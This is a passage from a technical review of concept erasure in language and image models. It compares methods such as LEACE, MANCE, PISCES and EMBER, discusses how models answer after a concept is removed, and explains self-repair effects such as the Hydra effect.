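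"No linear classifier can recover it" is therefore a narrow guarantee. Suppose that after an erasure, texts that don't mention Harry Potter all have the value 0 along some direction. Of the texts that do mention him, three quarters have the value 1 and a quarter have the value −3. Both groups average 0, so the guarantee holds and a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing. But checking whether the value is exactly 0 identifies every Harry Potter text. Even the raw value is informative, because it is higher for a Harry Potter text than for another text three times out of four. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal averages don't force AUROC, a common score for how well a classifier ranks cases, down to chance.

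The guarantee also applies only to the dataset as a whole, not to the groups within it. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender might be unreadable across all professions but still readable among nurses. For example, men might score higher than women along some direction among nurses and lower among surgeons, so that the differences cancel overall. To address this, they train each round's classifier on a single profession, chosen at random. An eraser for Harry Potter fitted to a broad mix of text could have the same weakness within fantasy fiction.

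A third limit is that later layers can restore the concept. *LEACE* proposes "concept scrubbing", which applies the formula at every layer in turn. This prevents linear classifiers from detecting the concept at any of those layers, but non-linear traces can still pass through.

### Erasing what non-linear probes can read

Several methods try to remove the non-linear information about the concept that remains. *Shielded Representations* (2023) describes iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP). It trains a small neural network to detect the concept, moves each state to the boundary between the network's "present" and "absent" predictions, and repeats. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) learns a projection that makes the whole distribution of states, not only its average, alike for each value of the concept. The user chooses how many dimensions the projection keeps. Keeping fewer removes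 more of the concept but also more of the other information in the states.

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) argue in *MANCE* that such edits do unnecessary damage when they move a state somewhere that no natural text would put it. Their method also follows a neural network's gradient, but restricts each step. For every state, it finds the most similar states from natural text and the main directions in which those vary. It keeps only the part of the step that lies along these directions, and limits the step's length according to how far away the similar states are. Every eight rounds it trains a new network, because removing the easiest signal can expose another one. The best version, MANCE++, begins with LEACE and a second formula that removes the largest differences in how the groups are spread. This second formula targets the kind of trace in the example above, where two groups had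 the same average but different spreads.

They tested 119 settings. Eighty involved facial attributes in images, and the other 39 paired each of 13 language models with the concepts of gender, safety, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each concept, they chose related information to protect, such as a person's profession when they removed gender. Leakage is how many percentage points more accurate a newly trained neural probe is than always guessing the most common label. The table gives average leakage in the language-model settings when accuracy in predicting the protected information could fall by at most 1 or 5 points. Each fraction shows how many settings had leakage at chance, out of those where the method stayed within the limit. Obliviator is an earlier non-linear method.

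| Method | Leakage, 1-point limit | At chance | Leakage, 5-point limit | At chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5/38 | 18.6 | 5/39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 7/38 | 13.7 | 8/39 |
| IGBP | 9.5 | 4/37 | 9.4 | 4/38 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13/39 | 4.0 | 13/39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19/33 | 0.0 | 34/38 |

Restricting the steps seems to matter. A version that took full steps of the same average size leaked 5.7 points at the tighter limit, and stayed within that limit in only 20 settings. The comparison with Obliviator is less certain because the paper's counts conflict. One table shows Obliviator within the 1-point limit in all 39 settings, and another shows it within that limit in only 13.

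Results also differed widely between concepts, which the averages don't show. Linear methods had already removed sycophancy, so MANCE gave no further improvement. Gender was the hardest to remove because it is strongly correlated with profession. MANCE++ brought gender down to chance in 3 of the 13 models with the 1-point limit and in 12 with the 5-point limit.

Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements rely on one type of probe and are not a guarantee. The probe is a small neural network, much like the ones MANCE trains to guide its edits, so a different kind of probe might still detect the concept. The researchers also checked for damage only to the information they had chosen to protect. Both scores come from probes, so they measure the model's states at one middle layer and not its answers. Gender is also a different sort of target from Harry Potter, because it is a label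 for a text rather than a large collection of facts. Hiding whether a text is about Harry Potter may not be the same as removing what the model knows about him.

### Suppressing shared units

The simplest way to suppress a concept with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is to set the concept's features to zero. This works badly when several concepts share features. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) looked at the 80 most active units for each of four parts of speech in Gemma-2-2B. (The paper calls these units neurons, but they are coordinates of the model's state, not the MLP neurons of the earlier sections.) All four parts of speech shared about 38% of the top units. An SAE with 16,000 features reduced this to about 18%, which is still a large overlap if the aim is to remove nouns and keep verbs.

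They propose weakening a shared unit according to how strongly its current value points to the target concept. Let $f_i(x)$ be how common the value $x$ is for that unit when concept $i$ is present. If all concepts are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the value came from concept $i$ is

$$\pi_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_m f_m(x)}$$

and the method, attenuation via posterior probabilities (APP), replaces $x$ with $(1 - \pi_i(x))\,x$. Suppose a unit has the value 4, and the densities at that value are 0.3 for nouns and 0.1 for the other three parts of speech put together. The probability of a noun is then 0.75, so APP reduces the value to 1. If the value is equally common for all four, APP only reduces it to 3. It leaves values alone when they lie more than 2.5 standard deviations from the concept's average, where the estimates are unreliable.

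APP did much less harm than zeroing. Fereidouni and colleagues measured selectivity as the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the others. For parts of speech, zeroing SAE features had a selectivity of 0 with all four SAEs they tried, as expected if zeroing disabled the whole classification. APP scored between 0.22 and 0.38. APP also raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, less than any other method in all 25 comparisons. For news topics in the model without an SAE, zeroing raised perplexity by 16.9 and APP by 0.4.

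These results partly support using SAEs for removal. APP was more selective on SAE features than on the model's own units in 38 of 40 comparisons, while zeroing was more selective on SAE features in only 19. But APP leaves some of the concept behind by design. Where a unit's values look the same for nouns and verbs, APP keeps most of the activity, including any that came from the noun. The selectivity score can't show how much this matters, because a method could score well by moderately damaging the target and leaving everything else almost intact.

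### Editing the MLP weights

All the methods described so far edit activations, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the edit. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik et al., 2025) addresses this with PISCES, a method that removes SAE features from the weights themselves.

The researchers start with SAEs that others had trained on the output of each MLP layer. This output is a sum of the neurons' fixed vectors, so they can run the same SAE on a single neuron's vector to see which features it contains. To find the features for a concept, they convert each feature into scores over the model's vocabulary, keep those whose highest- or lowest-scoring tokens clearly belong to the concept, and check the selection by hand. They edit only the neurons whose vectors contain one of these features strongly, because every pass through the SAE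 introduces a small error. They set the feature to a negative value in each of those vectors, rebuild the vector, and put it back in the model.

The researchers removed eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and uranium, from two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Five of the concepts came from ConceptVectors, the benchmark of Hong and colleagues. The researchers asked 50 open questions about each concept, as well as questions on similar topics, such as *The Lord of the Rings* and Marvel for Harry Potter. They tested general knowledge with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Finally, they retrained each edited model on text about the removed concept, leaving out any passage that contained an answer to the test questions, and asked the questions again.

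The PISCES paper compares its method with four others. MEMIT and AlphaEdit overwrite individual facts in the weights. RMU trains the model so that its internal states on text about the concept become more like random vectors, and ELM trains it towards outputs that show no knowledge of the concept. Each cell in the table gives accuracy as a percentage of the original model's, with Gemma first and Llama second.

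| Method | Concept | Similar topics | MMLU | Concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1 / 24.5 | 38.0 / 58.7 | 56.9 / 92.8 | 52.1 / 100.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 / 73.6 | 40.1 / 77.2 | 57.0 / 80.7 | 79.5 / 102.3 |
| ELM | 15.0 / 21.2 | 53.9 / 71.1 | 89.3 / 98.2 | 85.4 / 103.1 |
| RMU | 21.8 / 8.3 | 77.2 / 86.7 | 92.3 / 99.3 | 79.4 / 93.2 |
| PISCES | 14.3 / 7.7 | 84.1 / 87.6 | 97.2 / 99.4 | 51.5 / 65.4 |

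PISCES has the best figure in every column, but some of the leads are too small to mean much. On Llama, its results before retraining are practically the same as RMU's. The two differ clearly only after retraining, when RMU's model recovered nearly everything and PISCES's recovered about two thirds. On Gemma, MEMIT resisted retraining about as well as PISCES did, but it also cut the model's MMLU performance by more than 40%. A model may fail to relearn a concept because it is badly damaged, so the retraining column is hard to interpret without the two before it.

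Even the best method left a lot behind. Both PISCES models regained more than half of their original accuracy after retraining on text that contained none of the answers, so the knowledge was probably still somewhere in the weights. Gur-Arieh and colleagues edited only the MLPs, and they point out that attention heads may store knowledge too. Their method can also remove only what the SAE has captured as a feature. It worked well on golf and baseball, which had clear features, and worse on uranium, which lacked them. Using more features wasn't a simple solution, because models tended to lose more general knowledge when many features were selected for a concept, probably because small rebuilding errors add up.

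### Editing the embeddings

A model also stores knowledge in its token embeddings, the vectors it looks up for each token before the first layer. Editing the MLPs doesn't change the embedding for "Hogwarts". In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suspected that this was one reason erased knowledge comes back so easily, and built a method, EMBER, to edit the embeddings.

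EMBER takes the tokens that occur in 300 sentences about the concept and 300 unrelated sentences, and splits their embeddings into shared components. Each component can contribute to only a few tokens, so one component might link "Harry", "Hogwarts" and "wand". EMBER picks out the components that are much stronger in the concept's tokens, asks a language model to confirm that they fit the concept, and subtracts them from those tokens' embeddings, leaving the rest of each embedding unchanged. Edited models could still describe Prince Harry but no longer recognized Harry Potter. After an edit to remove Valentine's Day, a model still described the scent of a rose sensibly but got stuck repeating itself when asked to suggest a romantic film.

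Suslik and colleagues compared EMBER with mean ablation, which replaces the embeddings of the concept's tokens with the average embedding of the whole vocabulary. On multiple-choice questions about 18 concepts, where guessing would score 25%, the original Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.4%. It scored 69.6% after mean ablation and 45.8% after EMBER edited the same tokens. The researchers attribute the difference to EMBER removing the right component without spreading the change over many directions. That explains why random noise did badly, but it is less convincing for mean ablation, since replacing an embedding removes every component it had. EMBER may do better partly because it often subtracts more than the component it found, which pushes the token away from the concept. The average could also serve as a placeholder. The model receives the same unusual vector wherever a Harry Potter word belongs,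 and may be able to work out the topic from the rest of the question.

EMBER works best when added to an MLP method such as CRISP, which trains a model to suppress the SAE features that are active on the concept's text. On Llama, adding EMBER to CRISP reduced multiple-choice accuracy on the concept from 36.9% to 26.9%, close to chance, and raised accuracy on similar topics from 76.6% to 79.2%. After retraining, accuracy on the concept was 52%, compared with 76% for CRISP alone. The lowest accuracy after retraining was 35%, from EMBER combined with an MLP edit that Suslik and colleagues built. This combination did more damage to similar topics, where accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 92.4% in the original model.

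Removal appeared much more thorough on open questions than on multiple-choice ones. Gemma with CRISP answered only 2.1% of open questions about the concepts correctly but 32.9% of multiple-choice questions. With RMU, the figures were 7.3% and 43.4%. A model may therefore recognize an answer that it can no longer produce. PISCES has the same problem. Suslik and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because it mostly suppresses what the model writes and did poorly on multiple choice.

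EMBER also has gaps. It edits English tokens, so it wouldn't suppress the same concept in another language, and a question in Russian got past the original Harry Potter removal. Some models, such as Gemma, use one matrix both to read tokens and to produce them. In these models, Suslik and colleagues edit the input copy and leave the output copy intact. They admit that a knowledgeable attacker could copy the intact version over the edited one.

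### Leakage against damage

The best evidence that leakage and collateral damage are linked comes from image generators. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* that when two concepts overlap inside a model, no method can fully erase one without disturbing the other. They define a coefficient $\kappa$ as the share of the target concept's region of activation space that other concepts also occupy. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, they estimate $\kappa$ at 0.27 for castles, 0.81 for horses and 0.89 for dogs.

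Their argument runs as follows. Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws a horse. A prompt that used to produce a horse every time must now do so with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$. If moving the activations by one unit can change that probability by at most $L$, the edit has to move them by at least $(1 - \varepsilon)/L$. Donkeys and other neighbours share part of the horse region, so their activations move as well. The average movement $\gamma$ for concepts other than horses then satisfies

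$$\gamma \geq \frac{\kappa\,(1 - \varepsilon)}{L}$$

The last step is the most questionable. $\kappa$ is a share of the horse region, but $\gamma$ is an average over prompts for all the other concepts, most of which might be far from horses. The proof needs a further regularity assumption to get from $\kappa$ to $\gamma$. The proof also bounds how far activations move, which is not quite the same as how much worse the pictures get.

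In experiments that don't depend on the proof, Wang and colleagues tested 13 methods on five concepts. They measured leakage with indirect prompts, such as a jockey at a racetrack when the target was a horse, and damage with prompts for neighbours such as donkeys. No method suppressed more than 90% of direct requests while preserving more than 80% of the neighbours. STEREO had only 3.5% leakage through indirect prompts but preserved 18% of the neighbours, while SEOT preserved 85% but had 24.5% leakage. STEREO also did more damage where the overlap was greater, preserving 32% of the neighbours of castles and 2% of those of dogs.

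Overlap doesn't explain all of the damage. Another method, SLD, leaked less than STEREO, at 0.5%, and still preserved 59% of the neighbours. So even if there is a limit that no method can beat, STEREO is far from reaching it.

Nobody has shown that the same bound holds for language models, but some of the language results follow the same pattern. Avitan and colleagues had to allow more damage to profession to remove gender from most models. When Suslik and colleagues added EMBER to CRISP on Gemma, accuracy on open questions about similar topics recovered from 41.9% to 69.1%, but accuracy on the removed concepts also rose, from 2.1% to 10.1%. On multiple-choice questions, however, adding EMBER reduced both leakage and damage, so CRISP alone had done more damage than the removal required.

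## What the model answers after a concept is removed

When someone asks about a removed concept, the model may still give the right answer. It may also give an answer that fits a related concept, a generic answer, a specific but made-up answer, or incoherent text. Each outcome is a clue to how the model represents the concept, but each has more than one possible cause.

### Finding the features for China

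Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, recorded how a model's answers changed when they removed either a concept or a relation. They asked Gemma 2 2B for the capital, currency and main language of ten countries, and for the Spanish, French and German translations of 11 English words. They also asked for five transformations of each of eight verbs, such as its past tense or first letter. Each question combined a concept, such as China, with a relation, such as "capital city". The unedited model answered every question correctly.

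To find the features involved, the researchers ran an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and kept the five most active features at each token. They linked two features in adjacent layers if their activity across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. They then dropped any feature active on more than 1% of ordinary text, because such features are usually too general to interpret. The remaining linked features formed separate groups, each spanning several layers. The researchers set one group at a time to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Usually only two or three groups had a large effect.

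For the country questions, one of these groups represented the country and another represented the relation, such as capital or currency. The main China group was identical for both the capital and the currency questions. Eight of the ten country groups began in the first layer, while the relation groups were mostly in the second half of the model.

The researchers couldn't rely on the features' published descriptions to identify the groups. None of the groups from the prompts about Spain, for example, had a description that mentioned Spain. For countries, the researchers instead chose the groups whose removal changed the answers in the most interpretable way. This makes the results look tidier, because a group whose removal produced nonsense was unlikely to be chosen as the China group.

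The table shows some of the model's most likely next tokens, with their probabilities. "Ha" is the start of "Hausa" and "Ren" the start of "Renminbi".

| Question | Before | Concept removed | Relation removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of China | Beijing 97% | Madrid 39%, Warsaw 10%, Rome 9.5% | the 12%, China 6.7%, Beijing 6.4% |
| Currency of China | Yuan 80%, Ren 14% | Euro 64%, Lira 20% | Yuan 59%, Ren 14% |
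| Language of Nigeria | English 72%, Ha 11% | English 50%, French 31% | Nigeria 40%, English 14% |
| Spanish for "love" | Amor 41%, amor 19% | quotation mark 5.9%, El 4.9%, La 4.4% | Love 42%, love 14% |
| First letter of "break" | B 62%, b 17% | T 40%, C 11%, A 10% | K 30%, E 14%, k 13% |

### The right answer survives

After the Nigeria group was removed, the model still gave English as Nigeria's main language, but its lower-ranked answers changed from Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, all spoken in Nigeria, to French, Spanish, Arabic and Dutch. English probably remained the top answer because it is a good guess for a country the model can no longer identify. French could reflect some remaining knowledge that Nigeria is in West Africa, but when asked for the capital, the same edited model suggested Islamabad and Kathmandu, which are both in South Asia.

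The model still answered "yuan" without the currency group, but for a different reason. The China group was still active, and other features could presumably pick up the word "currency" in the question. A correct answer after a removal can therefore come from a lucky guess, the wording of the question, or parts of the representation that the removal missed.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, counted how often answers survive the removal of a concept in three other models. They used the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced earlier in 2026. A small change to a model's state in a middle layer slightly changes its state in a later layer. The Jacobian is a table of how strongly each number in the later state responds to each number in the earlier one. The lens is the average of these tables, here over 1,000 passages from Wikipedia.

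Researchers can use the lens to translate a middle-layer state into the words it is pushing the model towards. Given the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the lens can read "Italy" from the model's state, although the prompt never names the country. They can also use it in reverse, to find the middle-layer direction that promotes a chosen word. If $J$ is the average table and $\mathbf{u}$ is the vector by which the model scores that word at the end, the direction is

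$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{J^\top \mathbf{u}}{\lVert J^\top \mathbf{u} \rVert}$$

Wang and Reid removed such directions by projection, at every token position and over a range of layers. Qwen3.6-27B is an ordinary model with 64 layers, and they edited layers 24 to 48. The other two models reuse their layers. Ouro-2.6B runs the same 48 layers four times, and in these tests Huginn-0125 repeated a block of four layers 16 times. The table shows the share of each model's originally correct answers that stayed correct after the removal. Qwen originally had 36 correct answers, Ouro had 42 and Huginn had 28.

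| Directions removed | Qwen | Ouro | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt's key concept | 72% | 71% | 61% |
| The answer itself | 53% | 19% | 0% |
| An unrelated word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The ten that best describe the state | 64% | 0% | 4% |
| Ten random words | 97% | 88% | 93% |

Most answers stayed the same when the researchers removed the key concept's direction. That direction clearly has some effect, though, because removing an unrelated word's direction never changed an answer. Qwen even kept about half of its answers when the researchers removed the direction for the answer itself. Wang and Reid suggest that Qwen's middle layers represent the content in a more distributed way than the other models do. Another possibility is self-repair, in which later parts of a model make up for an ablation. Qwen's last layers, which the researchers didn't edit, may have put the answer back.

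The ten directions were the ones that together best described the model's state at each position, whatever they represented. They may not have included the key concept, so the ten-direction result is not evidence that the concept was removed more thoroughly. The drop from 72% to 64% also amounts to only three answers. The ablation removed little from Qwen, since even 50 such directions accounted for just 4.3% of the variation in its states. In Ouro they accounted for 21.5%, which probably partly explains why Ouro lost every answer.

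In Ouro, the result also depended heavily on how many directions Wang and Reid removed. When they removed the key concept's direction only during the second of the four runs through the layers, the model still gave all 42 answers. When they removed ten directions during that run, it gave six. They conclude that the later runs can rebuild a single missing direction but not everything lost by removing ten.

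The lens can also miss part of a concept. It has directions only for single tokens, and it detects only content that affects the model's upcoming output. If a model represents something about Italy that isn't affecting that output, the lens won't show it and the ablation may leave it in place. The surviving answers are therefore good evidence that one lens direction isn't the whole concept, but we can't tell from them where the rest is.

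### A related answer takes over

When Deng and colleagues removed the China group, the model still answered the question about China's capital with a capital city. This suggests that it represents "China" and "capital city" separately enough for researchers to remove one without disabling the other. The new answers, Madrid, Warsaw and Rome, look more like guesses at the capital of an unknown country than capitals of the countries most similar to China.

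The researchers found stronger evidence that concepts and relations are separate by replacing the missing group with another. They removed the China group, amplified the Nigeria group, and asked for the main language of China. The model answered "English" with a probability of 71%, and its next most likely answers were Yoruba, Hausa, "Nigeria" and Igbo. The other Nigerian languages make this more convincing than English alone, which could be a default guess.

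The researchers repeated this replacement for every pair of countries, words or verbs. They also replaced the relation, first alone and then together with the country, word or verb. The table shows how often the model gave the intended new answer.

| Questions | New concept | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

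These rates are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the amplification strength that worked best on the same questions. But the same test on the larger Gemma 2 9B gave similar results for countries, with 93%, 97% and 92%.

Deng and colleagues also repeated the country test with only the most influential feature from each group. This changed the country in 83% of cases, compared with 96% for the whole group. The difference supports their claim that concepts are spread over many features, but the spread is uneven, since one feature was usually enough to change the country.

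The model's answers sometimes kept traces of the original question. When the researchers removed "language" and amplified "currency" for a question about China, "Yuan" came first with 12%, but "Chinese" was still among the top five with 5.9%. When they tried to replace "fish" with "here" in a translation question, the model gave the Spanish or German word for "sea". When they replaced "fish" with "run", the Spanish answer was the word for "river". Other knowledge about water may have stayed active and combined with the new word, since rivers run. The researchers call these cases anecdotal, and because they also amplified a second concept, the results don't show what removing "fish" alone would do.

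After a concept is removed, the model can also give a wrong answer that is closely related to the right one. When asked for the first letter of "break", the model normally answers B. With the first-letter group removed, its top answer was K, at 30%, followed by E, lower-case k and A. These letters all occur in "break", but B was no longer among the top five. Deng and colleagues conclude that the group specifically represents first letters, so the model can still find a word's other letters without it. They add that the model may also hold more general letter information outside the group.

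The same test on "like" gives weaker support. The top answer after the removal was A, which isn't in the word, although I and E were also in the top five. A was already the third most likely answer before the removal, so it may be a common guess. For "break", K is the best evidence that knowledge of its spelling survived, because K hadn't been in the top five before.

### The answer turns generic

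When Deng and colleagues removed the group for "love" from the Spanish question, the model's most likely tokens were a quotation mark and the articles "El" and "La", none with a probability above 6%. The model was still producing Spanish but no longer favoured any particular word. When they removed the Spanish group instead, the model repeated "Love" in English. As with the capitals, the model seems to have lost one part of the question and kept the other.

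But a flat set of probabilities can mean that the model has no information about the concept, or that the ablation has made all its predictions less certain. The correct word might also be only slightly less likely than "El", in which case a small hint could bring it back.

Developers can also train a model to give generic answers. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, did this with Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), one of the methods that the PISCES study used for comparison. ELM compares the model's predictions when a prompt introduces the text as the work of an expert with its predictions when the supposed writer is a novice. It then trains the model to favour words that the novice would be more likely to use:

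$$P_{\text{erased}}(x) \propto P(x)\left(\frac{P(x \mid \text{novice})}{P(x \mid \text{expert})}\right)^{\eta}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the strength of the change. A second part of the training keeps the model's predictions on other text the same. Smaller models tended to produce nonsense after this, so the researchers added a third part that trains them on fluent replies. These replies begin by acknowledging a harmful topic and proposing a more cheerful one.

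When asked about the role of a protein of EBV (the Epstein–Barr virus) in cancer, one ELM model suggested turning to "something more fun and carefree" and rambled about computer viruses and video games. The question didn't say that EBV was a virus, so the mention of computer viruses suggests that the model retained this knowledge, or at least an association between EBV and viruses. The model had been trained to change the subject, so the change of subject reveals little about what knowledge remained.

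### The model invents an answer

When asked who Harry Potter's best friends are, the model answered "a talking cat and a dragon". Eldan and Russinovich's training with generic substitutes encouraged invented answers like this one. The answer still had the right form, two companions in a fantasy story, but the model had lost, or stopped using, the names.

Gandikota and colleagues later gave the same model four-choice questions about Harry Potter. It got 58.6% right, compared with 66.4% for the original model and 25% for guessing. An invented answer therefore doesn't show that the correct one is gone, since this model invented friends for Harry when it had to write an answer but could still pick out most of the answers it had gotten right before.

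Made-up answers can also be a sign of damage. Hinton and colleagues' network, for example, gave the exact meaning of the wrong word after losing one unit. An ELM model may have made a similar mistake about the moons of Mars, a subject that its training wasn't meant to affect. The original model put the orbit of Phobos about 9,377 kilometres from Mars. The edited model put Phobos 9,376 miles from the planet's surface, but in the same answer gave its orbit as about 3,700 miles. It had apparently kept the number and changed the unit. But this is a single answer, and the original model might make a similar mistake, so attributing it to the removal would require comparing many answers from both models.

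### The text breaks down

Some removals leave a model unable to write normally on the topic. When Gandikota and colleagues replaced both ELM's erasure target and its fluent replies with random material, the model answered a question about vaccines by repeating "crefactor" with rising numbers. Deng and colleagues report that Gemma's output became incoherent when they removed features that are active very often, which they had excluded from their groups. Amplifying features sometimes had a similar effect. When they tried to change a question about capitalizing "include" into one about its past tense, the likely tokens included "AddTagHelper" and "nahilalakip".

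Breakdown is the least informative outcome. The model might have used the removed parts for many things besides the concept, or the intervention might have pushed its states far outside their usual range. In either case, the model doesn't give the correct answer because it can hardly give any sensible answer, and it could still have the knowledge.

A model that has broken down will pass a test that only measures whether it reveals the concept. Gandikota and colleagues tested the removal method ELM on questions about biology that could be misused. Without the part of the training that protects other knowledge, the model scored 24.3%, close to guessing and below the 29.7% it scored with the full method. But its score on the general knowledge exam MMLU also fell, from 58.5% originally to 23.6%, so it had lost the other knowledge the exam covers along with the dangerous biology.

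The same problem makes it hard to interpret a small course project, published as a forum post, that tried to remove Harry Potter from Gemma 2 2B by switching off one SAE feature at a time. It tested one feature in each of three layers, using more than 1,000 prompts modelled on Eldan and Russinovich's. GPT-4 graded each answer from 0 to 3 for familiarity with the books, and the familiarity score is the average grade, rescaled from 0 to 1.

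| Feature removed | Familiarity | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.177 | 2.44 |
| Layer 3 | 0.010 | 2.93 |
| Layer 20 | 0.008 | 2.88 |
| Layer 25 | 0.012 | 2.77 |

Each removal cut the familiarity score by about 95%, which would be surprising if Harry Potter were spread over many features. But the model's prediction loss also rose, equivalent to 39% to 63% higher perplexity on ordinary web text that mostly has nothing to do with Harry Potter. A model with that much damage might fail to mention Hogwarts simply because it writes worse.

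The choice of features adds to the doubt. The layer 3 feature's published description was about Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, although it also responded strongly to "Harry Potter". The three features were very different but had almost the same effect on familiarity. Each may be essential, or the drop may have had a common cause unrelated to their content. Switching off an unrelated feature for comparison would have helped to settle this, but the project didn't do so. The unedited model's score was also low to begin with, and the post acknowledges that its answers were not very good. The results justify a better experiment, but they aren't evidence that one feature holds the model's knowledge of Harry Potter.

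### What a clean removal should look like

Gandikota and colleagues propose three criteria that together rule out most of these misleading successes. Innocence means the model no longer shows knowledge of the concept, even on multiple-choice questions. Seamlessness means it still writes fluently when asked about the concept. Specificity means its other abilities stay intact. They also test robustness, or whether the removal holds up when someone deliberately tries to recover the knowledge.

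The researchers describe the ideal as a model that behaves as if it had never encountered the concept during training. Such a model would have no reason to call the topic harmful. It might say that it doesn't know, or make a plausible guess that would sometimes be right. An ELM model that changes the subject may be fluent, but it doesn't quite meet this ideal.

Their measure of seamlessness is also limited. It uses a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, to measure how predictable the edited model's text is. Unpredictable text gets a bad score, which catches most gibberish. But the score doesn't depend on whether the text answers the question, so a fluent digression can score well. On one version of Llama 3, text from the RMU method even scored better than the original model's text (3.0 against 3.6, where lower is better).

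The table compares three removals of the Harry Potter concept from Llama 2 7B. Its columns give, in order, accuracy on the four-choice questions about the books, accuracy on MMLU, and the predictability score.

| Model | Harry Potter | MMLU | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.4% | 47.0% | 3.6 |
| Eldan and Russinovich | 58.6% | 43.1% | 3.4 |
| RMU | 51.0% | 44.2% | 3.7 |
| ELM | 38.3% | 45.3% | 3.4 |

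ELM removed the most knowledge and lowered MMLU scores the least. The model still scored 13 points above guessing, though some of that could come from questions that someone who hadn't read the books could answer by elimination. The comparison with RMU is less secure because Gandikota and colleagues say a more thorough search for RMU's best settings might have improved its results.

MMLU is too broad to reveal damage to closely related concepts, and Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that ELM causes some. In their biology and computer security tests, ELM slightly lowered accuracy on closely related subjects that they had wanted to protect. They didn't report a similar test for concepts closely related to Harry Potter.

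## How other parts of the network take over

After a concept is removed, the rest of a network can make up for the loss on two time scales. During a forward pass, the computation that produces one next token, the weights stay fixed and the remaining components respond to the changed input. When Wang and Reid deleted the direction for the right answer from Qwen's middle layers, the model still gave about half of its answers, perhaps because later layers put them back. Further training changes the weights, so neurons that had little to do with the concept can start to encode it.

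### Direct and total effects

Suppose attention head A adds 2.0 to the score of the right answer, and head B, in a later layer, adds 0.5. When a researcher removes A, B's contribution rises to 1.7. The score therefore falls from 2.5 to 1.7, a drop of 0.8 rather than 2.0.

The direct effect of removing A is the change in the score when every other component keeps its usual output. Here it is −2.0. The total effect is the change when later components can respond, which is −0.8. Self-repair is the difference between them:

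$$\text{self-repair} = \text{total effect} - \text{direct effect} = -0.8 - (-2.0) = 1.2$$

B has therefore restored 1.2 of the 2.0 that was lost, or 60%. A researcher who measured only the total effect would conclude that A mattered less than half as much as it did.

The direct effect can also be misleading. Many early components add nothing directly to the answer's score but supply information that later components depend on, so removing one has almost no direct effect and a large total effect. Measured self-repair is also a net figure. If removing A had disabled a third head that depended on it, the further drop in the score would have hidden some of B's compensation.

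### The Hydra effect

Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Some heads copy the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence. When the researchers removed these heads, others that had been doing little took over the copying. The researchers called these others backup heads and suspected that they came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one part.

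In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair. They used a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla and 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they ablated one whole attention layer or MLP at a time by replacing its output with its output on 15 other prompts, a method called resample ablation.

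The researchers had expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer might also break later layers that depend on it. Instead, the total effect was smaller for most prompts and layers. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

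McGrath and colleagues also found a second kind of compensation. Late MLPs often lower the score of the highest-scoring answer, which the researchers call erasure. When they removed an attention layer that supported the answer, these MLPs lowered its score less. In the middle of the network, the two kinds of compensation together restored about 70% of the lost score.

The two kinds are easy to confuse because both make an ablation look harmless. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model. An input $u$ reaches the output through a component $x$, which normally equals $u$, and a second component $f$ adds to the result:

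$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

If $f = -x$, the second component erases the first, and the output is always 0. If $f$ is 0 when $x = u$ and switches to $u$ otherwise, the output is always $u$. Deleting $x$ doesn't change the output of either network, but only the switching network has a second route to $u$. The erasing network never used $x$ to produce an output.

At deeper layers in Chinchilla, less of the compensation came from attention and more came from reduced erasure by the MLPs. The Hydra effect was clearest at layer 23 of 32, where the size of the loss best predicted the compensation. Almost all of the compensation there came from later MLPs, mostly through weaker opposition, rather than from another attention layer taking over.

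### Single heads and erasure neurons

Removing a whole layer is drastic, and the Chinchilla prompts were all questions of fact. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) instead removed single attention heads and measured the effect on ordinary text. Their main test ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of The Pile, the large and varied collection of text it was trained on. They repeated the measurements on models of several other families and sizes.

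Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. When a head was removed, the rest of the model might make up for almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another, where the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda had hoped to get cleaner results than McGrath by ablating smaller parts of the model, but the results were no cleaner. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

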